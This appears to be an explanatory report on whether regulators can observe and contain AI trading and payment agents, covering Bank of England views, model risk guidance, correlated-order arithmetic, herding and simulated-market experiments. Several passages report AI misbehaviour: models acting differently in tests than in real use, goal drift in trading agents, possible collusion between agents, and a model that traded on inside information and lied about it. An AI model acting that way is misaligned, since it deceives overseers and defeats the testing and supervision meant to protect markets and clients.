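# Whether regulators can observe and contain AI agents across the financial system

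## What the question is and where it came from

Banks, trading firms and payment companies have begun to use AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Financial regulators have long checked whether each firm controls its own models. Some now also want to know whether anyone would notice in time and be able to step in if many agents at many firms acted alike at once.

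Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, put this question in its current form on 30 June 2026, in a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that financial stability no longer depends only on how well firms use their models, but also on whether the system can "observe and contain" what those models do. The older question still matters, because a bank with a badly built agent can still lose its own money.

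To observe agents' combined behaviour, a regulator must detect it, attribute it to particular agents and the people or firms responsible for them, and understand its cause, all soon enough to act. A reconstruction that takes six months can inform new rules but can't help during the event. Prices and payment flows don't provide enough information. A falling price shows that many people or programs are selling, but not whether agents are behind the selling, whose agents they are, or whether they are all reacting to the same news or to the same flaw in a shared model.

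Containing the behaviour means limiting, slowing or stopping it before it damages the system. Somebody must have both the authority to do this and a technical control that works as fast as the agents. The control should also be reasonably precise, because a halt to all trading in a bond would end a wave of automated selling but also prevent a pension fund from raising cash it needs that afternoon. To stop only the agents, a regulator must be able to tell their orders from everyone else's.

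### What an AI agent is

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for protecting the stability of the British financial system, published a paper on AI called *Financial Stability in Focus*. The committee defined agentic AI as systems that can act autonomously to achieve specified goals by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting to changing surroundings. "Tools" here means other software the agent can operate, such as a price feed, a search engine or a bank's payment interface.

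Automated trading is much older than AI agents. The simplest trading algorithms follow a rule that a person wrote in advance, such as selling a tenth of a holding whenever the price falls by 3% within an hour. The same inputs always produce the same order, and anyone who can read the code can list every circumstance in which the program will sell. Firms moved well beyond such rules some time ago. The Bank of England described how hedge funds and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, progressed over several decades from standard statistical techniques to decision trees and neural networks. Each model still typically had one narrow job, such as predicting the price of a security, and the firm added layers around it for risk and time horizon. Where these firms used neural networks in 2025, they mostly ran them as rules-based systems with human input.

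An agent also differs from a chatbot, which produces text in reply to a request and then stops. A customer who asks a chatbot whether to sell some shares gets an argument for or against, and must still place the order. An agent may run on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many products), but its developer has also given it a goal, tools and permission to use them. If a fund manager told an agent to keep a portfolio's losses within a limit, the agent could search the morning's news, query prices, decide on a sale that no prewritten rule specified, send the order, check whether it went through and then revise the plan.

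Breeden described this change as the latest of three stages. Around the start of the decade, AI systems generated content on request. From late 2024, developers explicitly trained them to reason through requests, and now they can chain actions together. Breeden's shopping examples were instructions such as "book my holiday" or "refill my fridge", where the agent completes the purchase as well as suggesting it.

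What an agent is allowed to do matters more for financial risk than how clever it is. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) pointed out that a system that recommends an investment raises different problems from one that is allowed to buy it. Most firms are still cautious, and only 2% of respondents to a British survey in October 2026 reported using agents with broad autonomy.

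### Sound firms and a sound system

A financial stability authority tries to keep the financial system able to provide payments, credit, insurance and savings when something goes wrong. In Britain, the Financial Policy Committee is responsible for this. Its members include the governor of the Bank of England and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct. The committee considers the system stable if it absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them.

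Regulators divide financial oversight into two kinds. Microprudential oversight concerns the soundness of individual firms, including whether a bank has enough capital, understands its risks and controls its models. Macroprudential oversight concerns the resilience of the financial system as a whole. Its tools include the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks hold in ordinary times so that regulators can let them draw on it in bad ones. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept the UK buffer rate at 2% in March 2026. After the crisis in British government bonds (gilts) in autumn 2022, regulators also required the liability-driven investment funds that pension schemes use to keep enough liquid assets for very severe stress.

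The division exists because careful conduct by each firm can still leave the system unstable. A problem of this kind arose in early 2026, though it did not involve AI agents. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds that had borrowed against gilts cut their net borrowing by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Reducing debt in a volatile market is sensible for each fund, but a small number of funds held similar positions, and their selling amplified the rise in bond yields. Markets coped, but the committee worries that the next such unwinding could be disorderly.

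In its 2025 paper, the committee traced such episodes to firms that lack either the information or the incentive to consider the whole system when they act. The same concern applies to AI agents. An agent built only to pursue its owner's goal does not account for what happens if a thousand others do the same. The combined result can be harmful even if every agent works as intended, and supervisors who inspect agents one at a time may find nothing wrong.

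### How firms manage the risk of a model

The firm-level question has a well-developed answer called model risk management, the rules by which a firm documents, tests, approves and monitors the models it uses. The best-known version is SR 11-7, a supervisory letter the US Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, which set out a framework for how banks should develop, use, validate and govern models. It addressed the risk that a bank would make bad decisions because a model was wrong or because staff used a sound model for the wrong purpose.

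A bank follows roughly these steps when it builds a model to estimate how likely a small business is to default on a loan.

1. **Inventory.** The bank enters the model in a central list, with enough information for managers to understand its risks. The list covers models under development as well as those in use.
2. **Documentation.** The developers write down what the model is for, which data and assumptions they chose, and where it is likely to fail. If they leave the bank, their successors can still run and repair it.
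3. **Validation.** Experts with enough independence from the developers examine the model. They ask whether the design makes sense, and they compare its estimates with what borrowers actually did, often by running it on past data.
4. **Approval.** The bank decides whether staff may use the model, for which loans and within what limits. Validation normally comes first. If the business need is urgent the bank may go ahead without it, but should then restrict the model's use or watch it more closely.
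5. **Monitoring.** Staff keep checking the estimates against events. If the bank's customers change, or the economy does, they adjust the model, rebuild it or stop using it.

The principle behind the procedure is what the Federal Reserve called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get something changed. Validators need competence, the right incentives and influence. Someone is a poor validator if their bonus depends on the model's launch or if the trading desk can ignore them.

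American banks worked under SR 11-7 for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the steps above. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

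A footnote in the new text excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls from its general risk management. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the exclusion at a roundtable on 1 May and said that the Federal Reserve expected other governance practices to support the adoption of such systems. The OCC (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

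So the most developed guidance on controlling models in banks does not currently cover the systems that Breeden was talking about. A bank remains answerable for unsafe conduct whatever software it uses, but American banks have no agreed procedure to follow for agents, and examiners have no common standard for comparing banks' controls on them.

### Where agents strain the procedure

Deleting the footnote would not be enough to fix this. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The default model fits this definition because it produces a number, and a loan officer decides what to do with it. An agent's output may be a sale, a transfer or an email to a client, so a person may no longer have a chance to catch an error between the estimate and the action.

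The procedure also relies on the model staying the same after review. The Bank of England noted in 2025 that advanced AI models can learn from new data, so that their outputs change over time. An agent's behaviour can also change while its inventory entry stays the same, without the bank doing anything, because the supplier has updated the underlying foundation model or one of the agent's tools now returns different information.

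The American agencies treat a clear statement of a model's purpose as the start of sound development, and they warn that using a model beyond its purpose adds risk. The default model's purpose can be stated in one line. A bank can also state an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the steps, and may choose some that no one considered when writing the documentation. Breeden also raised the possibility that agents' objectives could drift from the original goals or from those of public policy.

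Ownership is also harder to settle. Model risk management requires identifiable people to be responsible for each stage of a model's life, and British rules go further by making named senior managers accountable for what happens in their areas. When a shopper's agent makes a payment, one company may have trained the foundation model and another built the agent on it, while the shopper gave the instruction, the shopper's bank released the money and a merchant accepted the order. If the payment was a mistake, each of them has some grounds for saying that someone else is responsible. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee has listed accountability, liability and compensation for such transactions among its unresolved questions.

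Validation suffers most because a validator tests a model under certain conditions and infers that it will perform similarly in use. Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations, which undermines that inference. In 2025 the Bank of England described an older problem, which is that neural networks can act in unexpected ways when markets no longer resemble their training data, and that good data are scarce in many markets to begin with. Trading agents are even harder to validate, because a test on past prices replays a market in which the agent was absent. Once the agent trades in size, its orders move prices, and so do the orders of other agents responding to it. The validator would need to know what those other agents will do, but they belong to competitors.

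Some of these complaints are not new. Banks have bought models from outside vendors for years without seeing the code, and recalibrated them as conditions changed. SR 26-2 has sensible advice on both. A bank could address much of the difficulty by testing more often, recording what the agent does and restricting what it can access, but these measures apply within one firm. The American agencies do ask banks to consider risk "in aggregate", including the danger that several models rest on the same assumptions or data, but only across each bank's own models. If six banks rely on the same foundation model, no bank's inventory will show that the other five use it too.

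### How the official view moved

Agents were a small part of the AI paper that the Financial Policy Committee published in April 2025. The committee set out four ways AI could threaten financial stability: through the core decisions of banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. It noted that agentic systems were not yet widespread, and described a world of autonomous models as a scenario that could add significant risk. Its main practical conclusion was that the authorities should monitor developments through surveys, conversations with firms and existing market data. But it accepted that macroprudential measures might become necessary even where each firm's own risks were under control.

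The House of Commons Treasury Committee found this too passive and accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected the charge in a letter that the lawmakers published in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Breeden's letter cited tests that simulate herding, in which traders follow what others do instead of their own information.

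By then the Financial Policy Committee had looked at the evidence again, and at its meeting of 27 March 2026 it found little sign that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions in lending, insurance or trading. It said firms had judged such systems too hard to interpret and predict, so that the risks of using them for important work outweighed the gains. The committee expected this commercial judgement to change as the technology improved, perhaps quickly.

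The committee also said it would not simply trust firms to get the calculation right, because a firm that deploys agents collects the profit while other people bear part of the harm if payment fraud rises or markets become more prone to sharp movements. Economists call such harms negative externalities. In the record of the meeting, which the Bank released in April, the committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

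Breeden's speech followed in June. It treated cyberattack as the most urgent subject, followed by agents in trading and payments, and Breeden accepted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden argued for acting early because AI was advancing quickly. By the figures Breeden quoted, the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Breeden also doubted a popular safeguard known as the human in the loop, which requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Relying on it for everything that agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden thought existing rules were not designed with autonomous agents in mind and might need more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability, though whether that calls for new rules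 remains in dispute. For markets, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches but did not propose any.

The same question appears in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July, in a chapter finished four days before the speech, so the committee already shared the deputy governor's position. The committee was more precise about what regulators and the rest of the system would need to keep agents' collective behaviour under control, namely "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms". The first two terms divide Breeden's "observe" into access to the facts and measures that make sense of them. On payments, the committee took up the International Monetary Fund's point that AI systems are probabilistic, whereas a payment system has to give a predictable and legally certain result every time. Bank staff had begun detailed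 studies of both areas and a joint project to simulate markets of AI agents. The committee described the risks beyond cyberattack as less immediate and "in some cases more speculative".

The warnings had grown stronger by November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported on 12 November that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. In July the committee had written about what agents might do, but in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after Jakubowski's article, it cited recent incidents that had shown how difficult it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting ones. It still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according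 to Business Quarter, and asked that safeguards grow with the authority and independence that firms give to agents.

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the committee's question changed much more than its evidence of agents being used in finance. That is defensible, because the tools for observing and containing agents would take time to build, and firms could stop holding back before they are ready. But the system-level question is still mostly about a danger that officials foresee, while the firm-level question is based on decades of model failures. The two questions also call for different evidence and remedies.

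| | Firm-level question | System-level question |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators ask | Does this firm use its models and agents well? | Can the system observe and contain what agents at many firms do together? |
| Unit examined | One model or agent, and the firm that answers for it | The combined orders, payments and positions of agents across firms |
| Evidence needed | Inventory, documentation, validation results and records of what the agent did | Which activity comes from agents, for whom they act, which models they share and how alike they behave under stress |
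| Remedy | Repair, restrict or withdraw the agent; strengthen the firm's controls | Slow or halt activity across firms; require larger buffers or less borrowing; oversee shared suppliers |
| Example of a failure | An agent exceeds its trading limit and loses the firm's money | Many agents, each within its limits, sell the same bond within minutes |

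## How separate agents can move the whole system

Suppose a hundred funds each run one AI agent that trades British government bonds. Every agent has passed its firm's tests, and on a typical afternoon each buys or sells about £1 million of bonds. No dealer would notice an order of that size. Whether dealers notice the hundred orders together depends on how far the agents tend to trade in the same direction at the same time, which none of the funds measures.

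### Adding up the orders

The first agent's net order over the afternoon is q₁, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and so on up to q_N for the last agent. The market has to absorb the sum, Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. We assume that every agent's order varies around zero with the same variance s², so the standard deviation s is roughly the size of a typical order. We also assume that any two agents' orders have correlation r, where 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that they always move together.

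The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances of s² each, and N(N−1) ordered pairs with a covariance of r·s² each. So:

Var(Q) = N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s² = N·s²·[1 + (N−1)r]

With N = 100 and r = 0, the variance is 100s² and the standard deviation is 10s, or £10 million, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If r = 0.3, the bracket is 30.7, so the variance is 3,070s² and the standard deviation is about 55s, or £55 million. No agent trades more in the second case, but the typical imbalance the market must absorb is more than five times larger.

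| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the combined order | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 100 |
| 0.01 | 14s | 50 |
| 0.1 | 33s | 9 |
| 0.3 | 55s | 3 |
| 1 | 100s | 1 |

The last column is N/[1 + (N−1)r], a measure that *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies to AI agents that manage people's savings. At r = 0.3, the average of the hundred orders varies as much as the average of about three independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to spot by comparing two agents, doubles the variance compared with independent orders.

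Adding agents does not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the average order instead of the total: (1−r)s²/N + r·s². The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second stays the same.

The formula is a simplification because real agents differ in size, and a few large ones would dominate. It still holds if the correlations differ from pair to pair, with r as their average. A large imbalance isn't always harmful. A deep market can easily absorb £55 million of sales, and if the bonds were overpriced, the selling is useful.

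A validator at one of these funds can run the agent on past data, see that its orders have a standard deviation of £1 million, and check its losses and limits. These figures are the same whether r is 0 or 0.3. Each of the 4,950 pairs among the hundred agents spans two competing firms, so no firm's validation file contains r. Ross and colleagues point out that a model can do well on every standard evaluation and still add to the part of the variance that never cancels.

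A firm that runs many agents can at least check for correlation among its own. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents and warns that if they share a base model, their apparent diversity could be "a single hidden bet".

### Common models and common data

The simplest reason for r to exceed zero is that agents at different firms run on the same foundation model or read the same data, so they respond alike to the same signal. For example, a central bank might publish an ambiguous statement. A news service delivers it to all hundred funds within a second, most of the agents interpret it as bad for bonds, and each of those agents sells an amount well within its limits. Their behaviour is correlated, but it isn't herding because no agent is following another. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates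 Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) argued that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information.

There is good evidence that models behave alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that corrected a mispriced asset. What remained was correlated across models, with an implied r of about 0.48, so averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single one. More capable models were more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but seven models is a small sample.

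Studies of forecasting give similar figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

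These correlations, however, are between answers to identical questions, and real firms' agents work with different prompts, private data, mandates and risk limits. A pension fund's agent may have to hold long-dated bonds that a hedge fund's agent is free to sell short. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) separates what an agent recommends from what reaches the market after approvals and limits. The r that matters is the correlation between executed orders. Two agents may recommend the same trade, but one firm may execute it at once while the other waits for its investment committee.

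The objection is sound, but firms would have to differ a great deal before their agents' orders came close to cancelling out. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the individual client's circumstances. In September 2026, one provider had about 80% of chatbot use. At that concentration, Kohli's assumption gives a correlation between agents' views of about 0.49. If clients were spread evenly over countless providers, the correlation would still be about 0.29, because different companies' models agree so much. If clients' circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, it would fall to about 0.16 at the September 2026 concentration. Even then, a hundred agents would have a combined standard deviation roughly 40 times that of a single agent.

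The obvious remedy is for firms to use different models, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ross and colleagues doubt that it addresses the main cause, since capable models from rival companies agree anyway. In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients across more providers had almost no effect on the worst market-wide falls. Shared views mostly led agents to switch from one stock to another, so they crowded into particular securities but did not all leave the market.

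Using different models does limit the damage when one of them goes wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once. Kohli simulated such a fault by making one provider's model too pessimistic for five days. The share index fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. A firm can also combine language models with conventional optimisation software, whose errors have other causes. Regulators could reduce this variety by approving only a short list of AI suppliers, which Adrian advised against.

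### Agents that react to each other's trades

Agents built on different models can come to act alike if they watch the same market, because each agent's trades change the prices that the others see. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes the similarity that agents start with from the similarity they adopt because it benefits them.

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada described how separate agents can spread a sell-off in a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). One fund's agent sells after a shock. Other agents notice the falling price or the unusual volume and infer that the seller is in trouble or knows something they don't. They sell too, and the next agents take those sales as further confirmation. The agents don't communicate or agree to act together, so the behaviour is legal, and Danielsson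 and Uthemann think the authorities can do nothing to prevent it.

In a simple model, agents respond to each 1% fall in price by selling enough to push it down a further k%, where k is less than 1. Each fall then causes a smaller one, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1−k)% in total. The initial fall doubles with k = 0.5, becomes five times as large with k = 0.8, and twenty times as large with k = 0.95. Small changes in how strongly agents react therefore matter a lot when the reaction is already strong. In Kohli's full simulation, the selling spirals stopped at every level of adoption considered realistic, because each extra sale moved the price by less than the one before.

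Markets had this problem long before language models. In October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, which used a formula to sell automatically as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings cut their positions at the same time.

A good economic objection to this whole account is that traders can profit by acting differently from the rest. If ninety agents dump a sound bond, the other ten can buy it cheaply and profit when the price recovers. In normal conditions this probably keeps r down without a regulator's help. But the buyers need cash and lenders who will tolerate losses while the price is still falling. An agent whose risk limit forces it to sell can't buy the bond, even if it recognizes that the bond is underpriced.

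### Why agents may calm small shocks and worsen large ones

Danielsson uses strategic complementarities to explain when each tendency wins. These are situations where each participant gains more from an action if others take it too. The standard example is withdrawing money from a bank when other depositors are doing the same. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) reduces an investor's decision at the start of a crisis to running or staying. Running means selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding, while staying means holding assets or buying them.

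An investor who doesn't sell may go bankrupt if a crisis follows, but one who sells will have accepted a low price for nothing if it doesn't. Whether a crisis follows depends largely on what everyone else does, so it makes sense for each investor to predict what the majority will do and do it first.

A small shock doesn't threaten the survival of an agent's owner, so the agent can quickly calculate that the price has fallen too far, and buy. Many agents doing this will correct small disturbances faster than human traders would, and the market will look calmer. After a shock large enough to threaten firms' survival, the same skill makes the disturbance worse, because every agent can work out that the first to sell gets the best price and that the other agents can work this out too.

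Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect lower volatility from day to day but more extreme movements when they occur. This would be hard for a regulator to detect, because markets would go through long quiet periods whether or not the extremes had become worse. In Kohli's simulation, annual index volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so regulators might learn little from the usual statistics.

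Agents may also be least reliable in a crisis, because their training data contain few examples and each crisis differs from the last. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites figures that put systemic crises in a typical developed country at about one year in 43. Danielsson and Uthemann also note that much endogenous risk, which comes from participants' reactions to one another, becomes visible only under extreme stress.

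The argument is theoretical and treats AI as a rational maximiser, but language models may not behave that way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, agents built on language models herded less than human subjects did. Even rational agents would not necessarily run, since they would stay if they expected the others to stay.

Danielsson suggests changing those expectations with emergency support facilities that start automatically under published conditions, for instance when prices have fallen by 10%. Central banks usually prefer to decide on such support case by case. If agents know that support will arrive after a 10% fall, they have less reason to adopt strategies that pay off only after a deeper one. But firms can also exploit a published trigger, and it may encourage them to take bigger risks beforehand.

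### Speed beyond human intervention

If the sales in these examples took a week rather than ten minutes, some firms would reconsider, buyers would find money, and officials would call the sellers. But agents can read the news, revise a forecast and change a position in seconds. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than the days or weeks they once took. Much of the selling may be over by the time supervisors notice an abnormal price.

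Speed also makes each sale more damaging, because fewer buyers are available in a minute than over a whole day. To isolate this effect, Kohli simulated two kinds of automated adviser with identical opinions. One checked risks daily, traded immediately and became more active when markets moved. The other reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The faster adviser's worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the slower one's.

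Kohli then replayed real market episodes with fast agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slow declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point. These figures come from one model of one type of investor, but they suggest that agents are most dangerous when a shock is sudden.

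Markets were already moving faster than people could react years ago, as the flash crash of 2010 showed. Agents would extend that speed to decisions that still take people hours or days, such as whether to keep lending to a troubled counterparty.

Firms can reduce the danger by slowing their agents down, or at least by making them less likely to act at the same time. Kohli's simulation gave agents different thresholds for cutting risk, spread their sales over time and capped their share of trading. Together, these measures reduced the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the thresholds worked best for rules that sell when volatility rises, and spreading sales worked best for those that sell after a client has lost a set amount. However, a firm that slows down alone will sell last and get the worst price, so these measures probably need backing from a regulator or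 an industry agreement.

### Objectives that drift

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call an agent's freedom to choose its own steps "solution autonomy". They point out that an agent built elsewhere may tolerate quite different risks from its user, who may have no way to tell. A fund might ask its agent for steady long-term returns, then find in a bad week that the agent gives most weight to avoiding immediate losses.

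Researchers have observed drift of this kind in simulations. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents using a simulated stock trader with two conflicting aims, profit and low emissions. All the agents strayed from their assigned goal under pressure, and they strayed further after spending longer on the competing goal. Explicitly telling them to ignore competing goals reduced the drift significantly. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer models recognised their original goal after pursuing another for a while, but they varied in how well they returned to it. Many also drifted after reading the record of an earlier simulation in which the goal had changed.

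Drift at a single firm mainly affects that firm, and if many agents drifted in unrelated directions, the effects would largely cancel out. The effects would add up if the agents shared a base model with the same undetected bias towards safety, or if one shock pushed them all towards the same substitute goal. Agents that read each other's output might also spread the drift. Nobody has shown this happening between firms, and of the four mechanisms, this one has the least system-level evidence.

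An agent that follows its owner's wishes perfectly can still act against public policy, because the owner may want to be the first to sell. Regulators normally deal with that conflict by penalising the bank, which then disciplines its staff. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this stops working when the bank delegates to AI, because fines and lost bonuses don't deter an algorithm. They cite an experiment in which a language model told to obey securities law traded on inside information and lied about it.

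Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents themselves. Officials would have to state those objectives precisely, because "Prevent the failure of important institutions" does not specify which trades an agent should make. But a precise rule could backfire by giving every agent the same instruction. For example, if no agent may sell a bond once it has fallen by 5%, they all have a reason to sell just before it reaches that threshold.

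### Agents compared with people

Human traders also act alike. The hedge funds that sold gilts together in early 2026 did so without AI agents, as did the portfolio insurers who sold together in 1987. The useful comparison is therefore between agents and the people they would replace. Danielsson believes that people are more varied than agents and so more stabilising, but Adrian thinks that well-governed AI could correct human biases and make decisions more diverse.

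Applying the forecasting figures to orders gives a rough comparison. A hundred people whose orders had a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range for human forecasters' errors, would produce a combined standard deviation of about 46s. A hundred agents at 0.77 would produce about 88s, slightly less than double. Assuming that people act independently would put their figure at 10s and greatly overstate the difference. The comparison assumes that orders would be as correlated as forecasting errors, though differing mandates should make them somewhat less so.

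Real trading records could settle much of this. Researchers would need to compare agents' orders with those of people who have similar mandates and see the same news. If the agents' orders were no more alike than the people's, there would be much less reason to worry about common models. Researchers could also examine trading on the day a provider updates a widely used model. A joint change at the firms that use it, and nowhere else, would suggest that the model caused it. The timing of orders could help separate the first two mechanisms, because agents responding to a common signal should trade almost simultaneously, while agents reacting to each other's trades should trade in sequence. All of these comparisons would have to include periods of stress, since Danielsson's theory predicts reassuring results in calm ones.

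The existing evidence falls well short of this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research that found orders for the shares of hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. That fits the idea of shared errors, but the research concerns the general availability of a chatbot and does not identify trades by autonomous agents. Statistical measures of herding have existed for years, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, which surveys the research on trading agents, found no study that applied them to agents in live markets. It also found none that recorded coordination between agents at different firms.

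## What simulated markets show about AI agents

Regulators can't yet learn much by watching AI agents trade, because few agents trade on their own. St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Researchers have therefore built artificial markets and put AI models in them.

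Some simulated markets are laboratory games. Researchers take a published experiment with human volunteers and give AI models the same instructions, so they can compare the models directly with people. Others are agent-based models, in which a computer simulates many traders and prices emerge from their orders. Simulated traders used to follow rules written by the researcher, but a language model can now make each decision. Central banks also run stress exercises, in which real firms describe how they would respond to an imagined crisis.

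### Whether AI models follow the crowd

The most direct evidence on herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026). They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 professionals from London financial institutions and published in 2009.

Participants trade one asset, whose price starts at 50 and whose true value is either 0 or 100. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0). Participants state in advance what they would do on seeing each colour. A computer then picks one participant to trade, and the price adjusts. Someone who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the hint. Someone who would buy on either colour is ignoring it, and is herding if most earlier traders bought.

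Hansen and Lee gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each model played the role of all 32 participants, in four sessions of eight rounds. In one version of the game, everyone knows that news has arrived, so the price fully reflects each trade and following one's own hint is always best. The professionals did this in 46% of decisions and the models in 61% on average, with individual models ranging from 37% to 98%. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions. The models never herded, but they traded against the crowd 9% of the time, which was also a mistake.

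In the other version, copying earlier trades can be profitable. News has only a 15% chance of arriving. Traders who receive a hint know that news has arrived, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The market maker therefore moves the price too little after each trade, so earlier trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect.

In one session, the price had risen to about 62 after four purchases and one sale. An informed trader knows that each earlier trade probably came from another informed trader, so each net purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26. Three net purchases make the odds 11.5 to 1. A blue hint reduces them to about 4.9 to 1, but the expected value is still 83, well above the price, so the trader should buy whatever the hint. The market maker assumes that most trades are random and multiplies the odds by only 1.17 for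 each net purchase, which is how the price reached 62. Claude 3.7 left the earlier trades out of its calculation. It valued the asset at 70 on a white hint and 30 on a blue one, and chose to sell on blue.

The table gives the results for this version. The last column comes from a further test in which Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI models | AI models told when herding pays |
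|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint on both colours | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed it on one colour, did not trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Ignored the hint when there was no majority to follow | 3.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Did not trade on either colour, or made an error | 17.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the extra guidance, the models' average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0, and its standard deviation more than doubled. When Hansen and Lee instead raised the promised reward to £1 million per unit of profit, herding rose only to 0.4%. The larger reward didn't help because the models had failed to treat earlier trades as informative. The low herding rate may not last, since a trading firm has good reason to correct that failure and a more capable model might correct it unaided.

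The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would trade alike. It gives each participant a separate hint, whereas real agents that read the same news can trade the same way without herding. The models' mistake could also make them trade alike, since any agent that values the asset at either 70 or 30 will sell above 70 and buy below 30, whatever its hint. In one session, two agents were ready to buy at 15.52 whichever colour their hint was, although four of the six previous decisions had been sales. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave shared models and collusion to other research.

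A smaller test suggests that the models' apparent rationality is fragile. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the models followed their hints in 98.5% of decisions. Swapping the colours did not change the economics of the game, but the models then followed their hints in only 50.8% of decisions and did the exact opposite of what the hints implied in a quarter.

### Whether their markets stay near fair value

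Forecasts influence prices, and prices influence the next forecasts. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) studied this loop with six agents, all running on GPT-3.5 or all on GPT-4, which forecast a price over 50 periods. They compared two markets, each with an equilibrium price of 60:

- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)
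- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

If all six agents forecast a price of 70 in the first market, the actual price is about 69.5, so the forecast nearly comes true. Shares and houses work like this because people who expect higher prices buy, which pushes prices up. In the second market, the same forecast produces a price of about 50.5, as when farmers who expect high prices plant too much and the surplus pushes prices down. A small random amount is added to the price each time.

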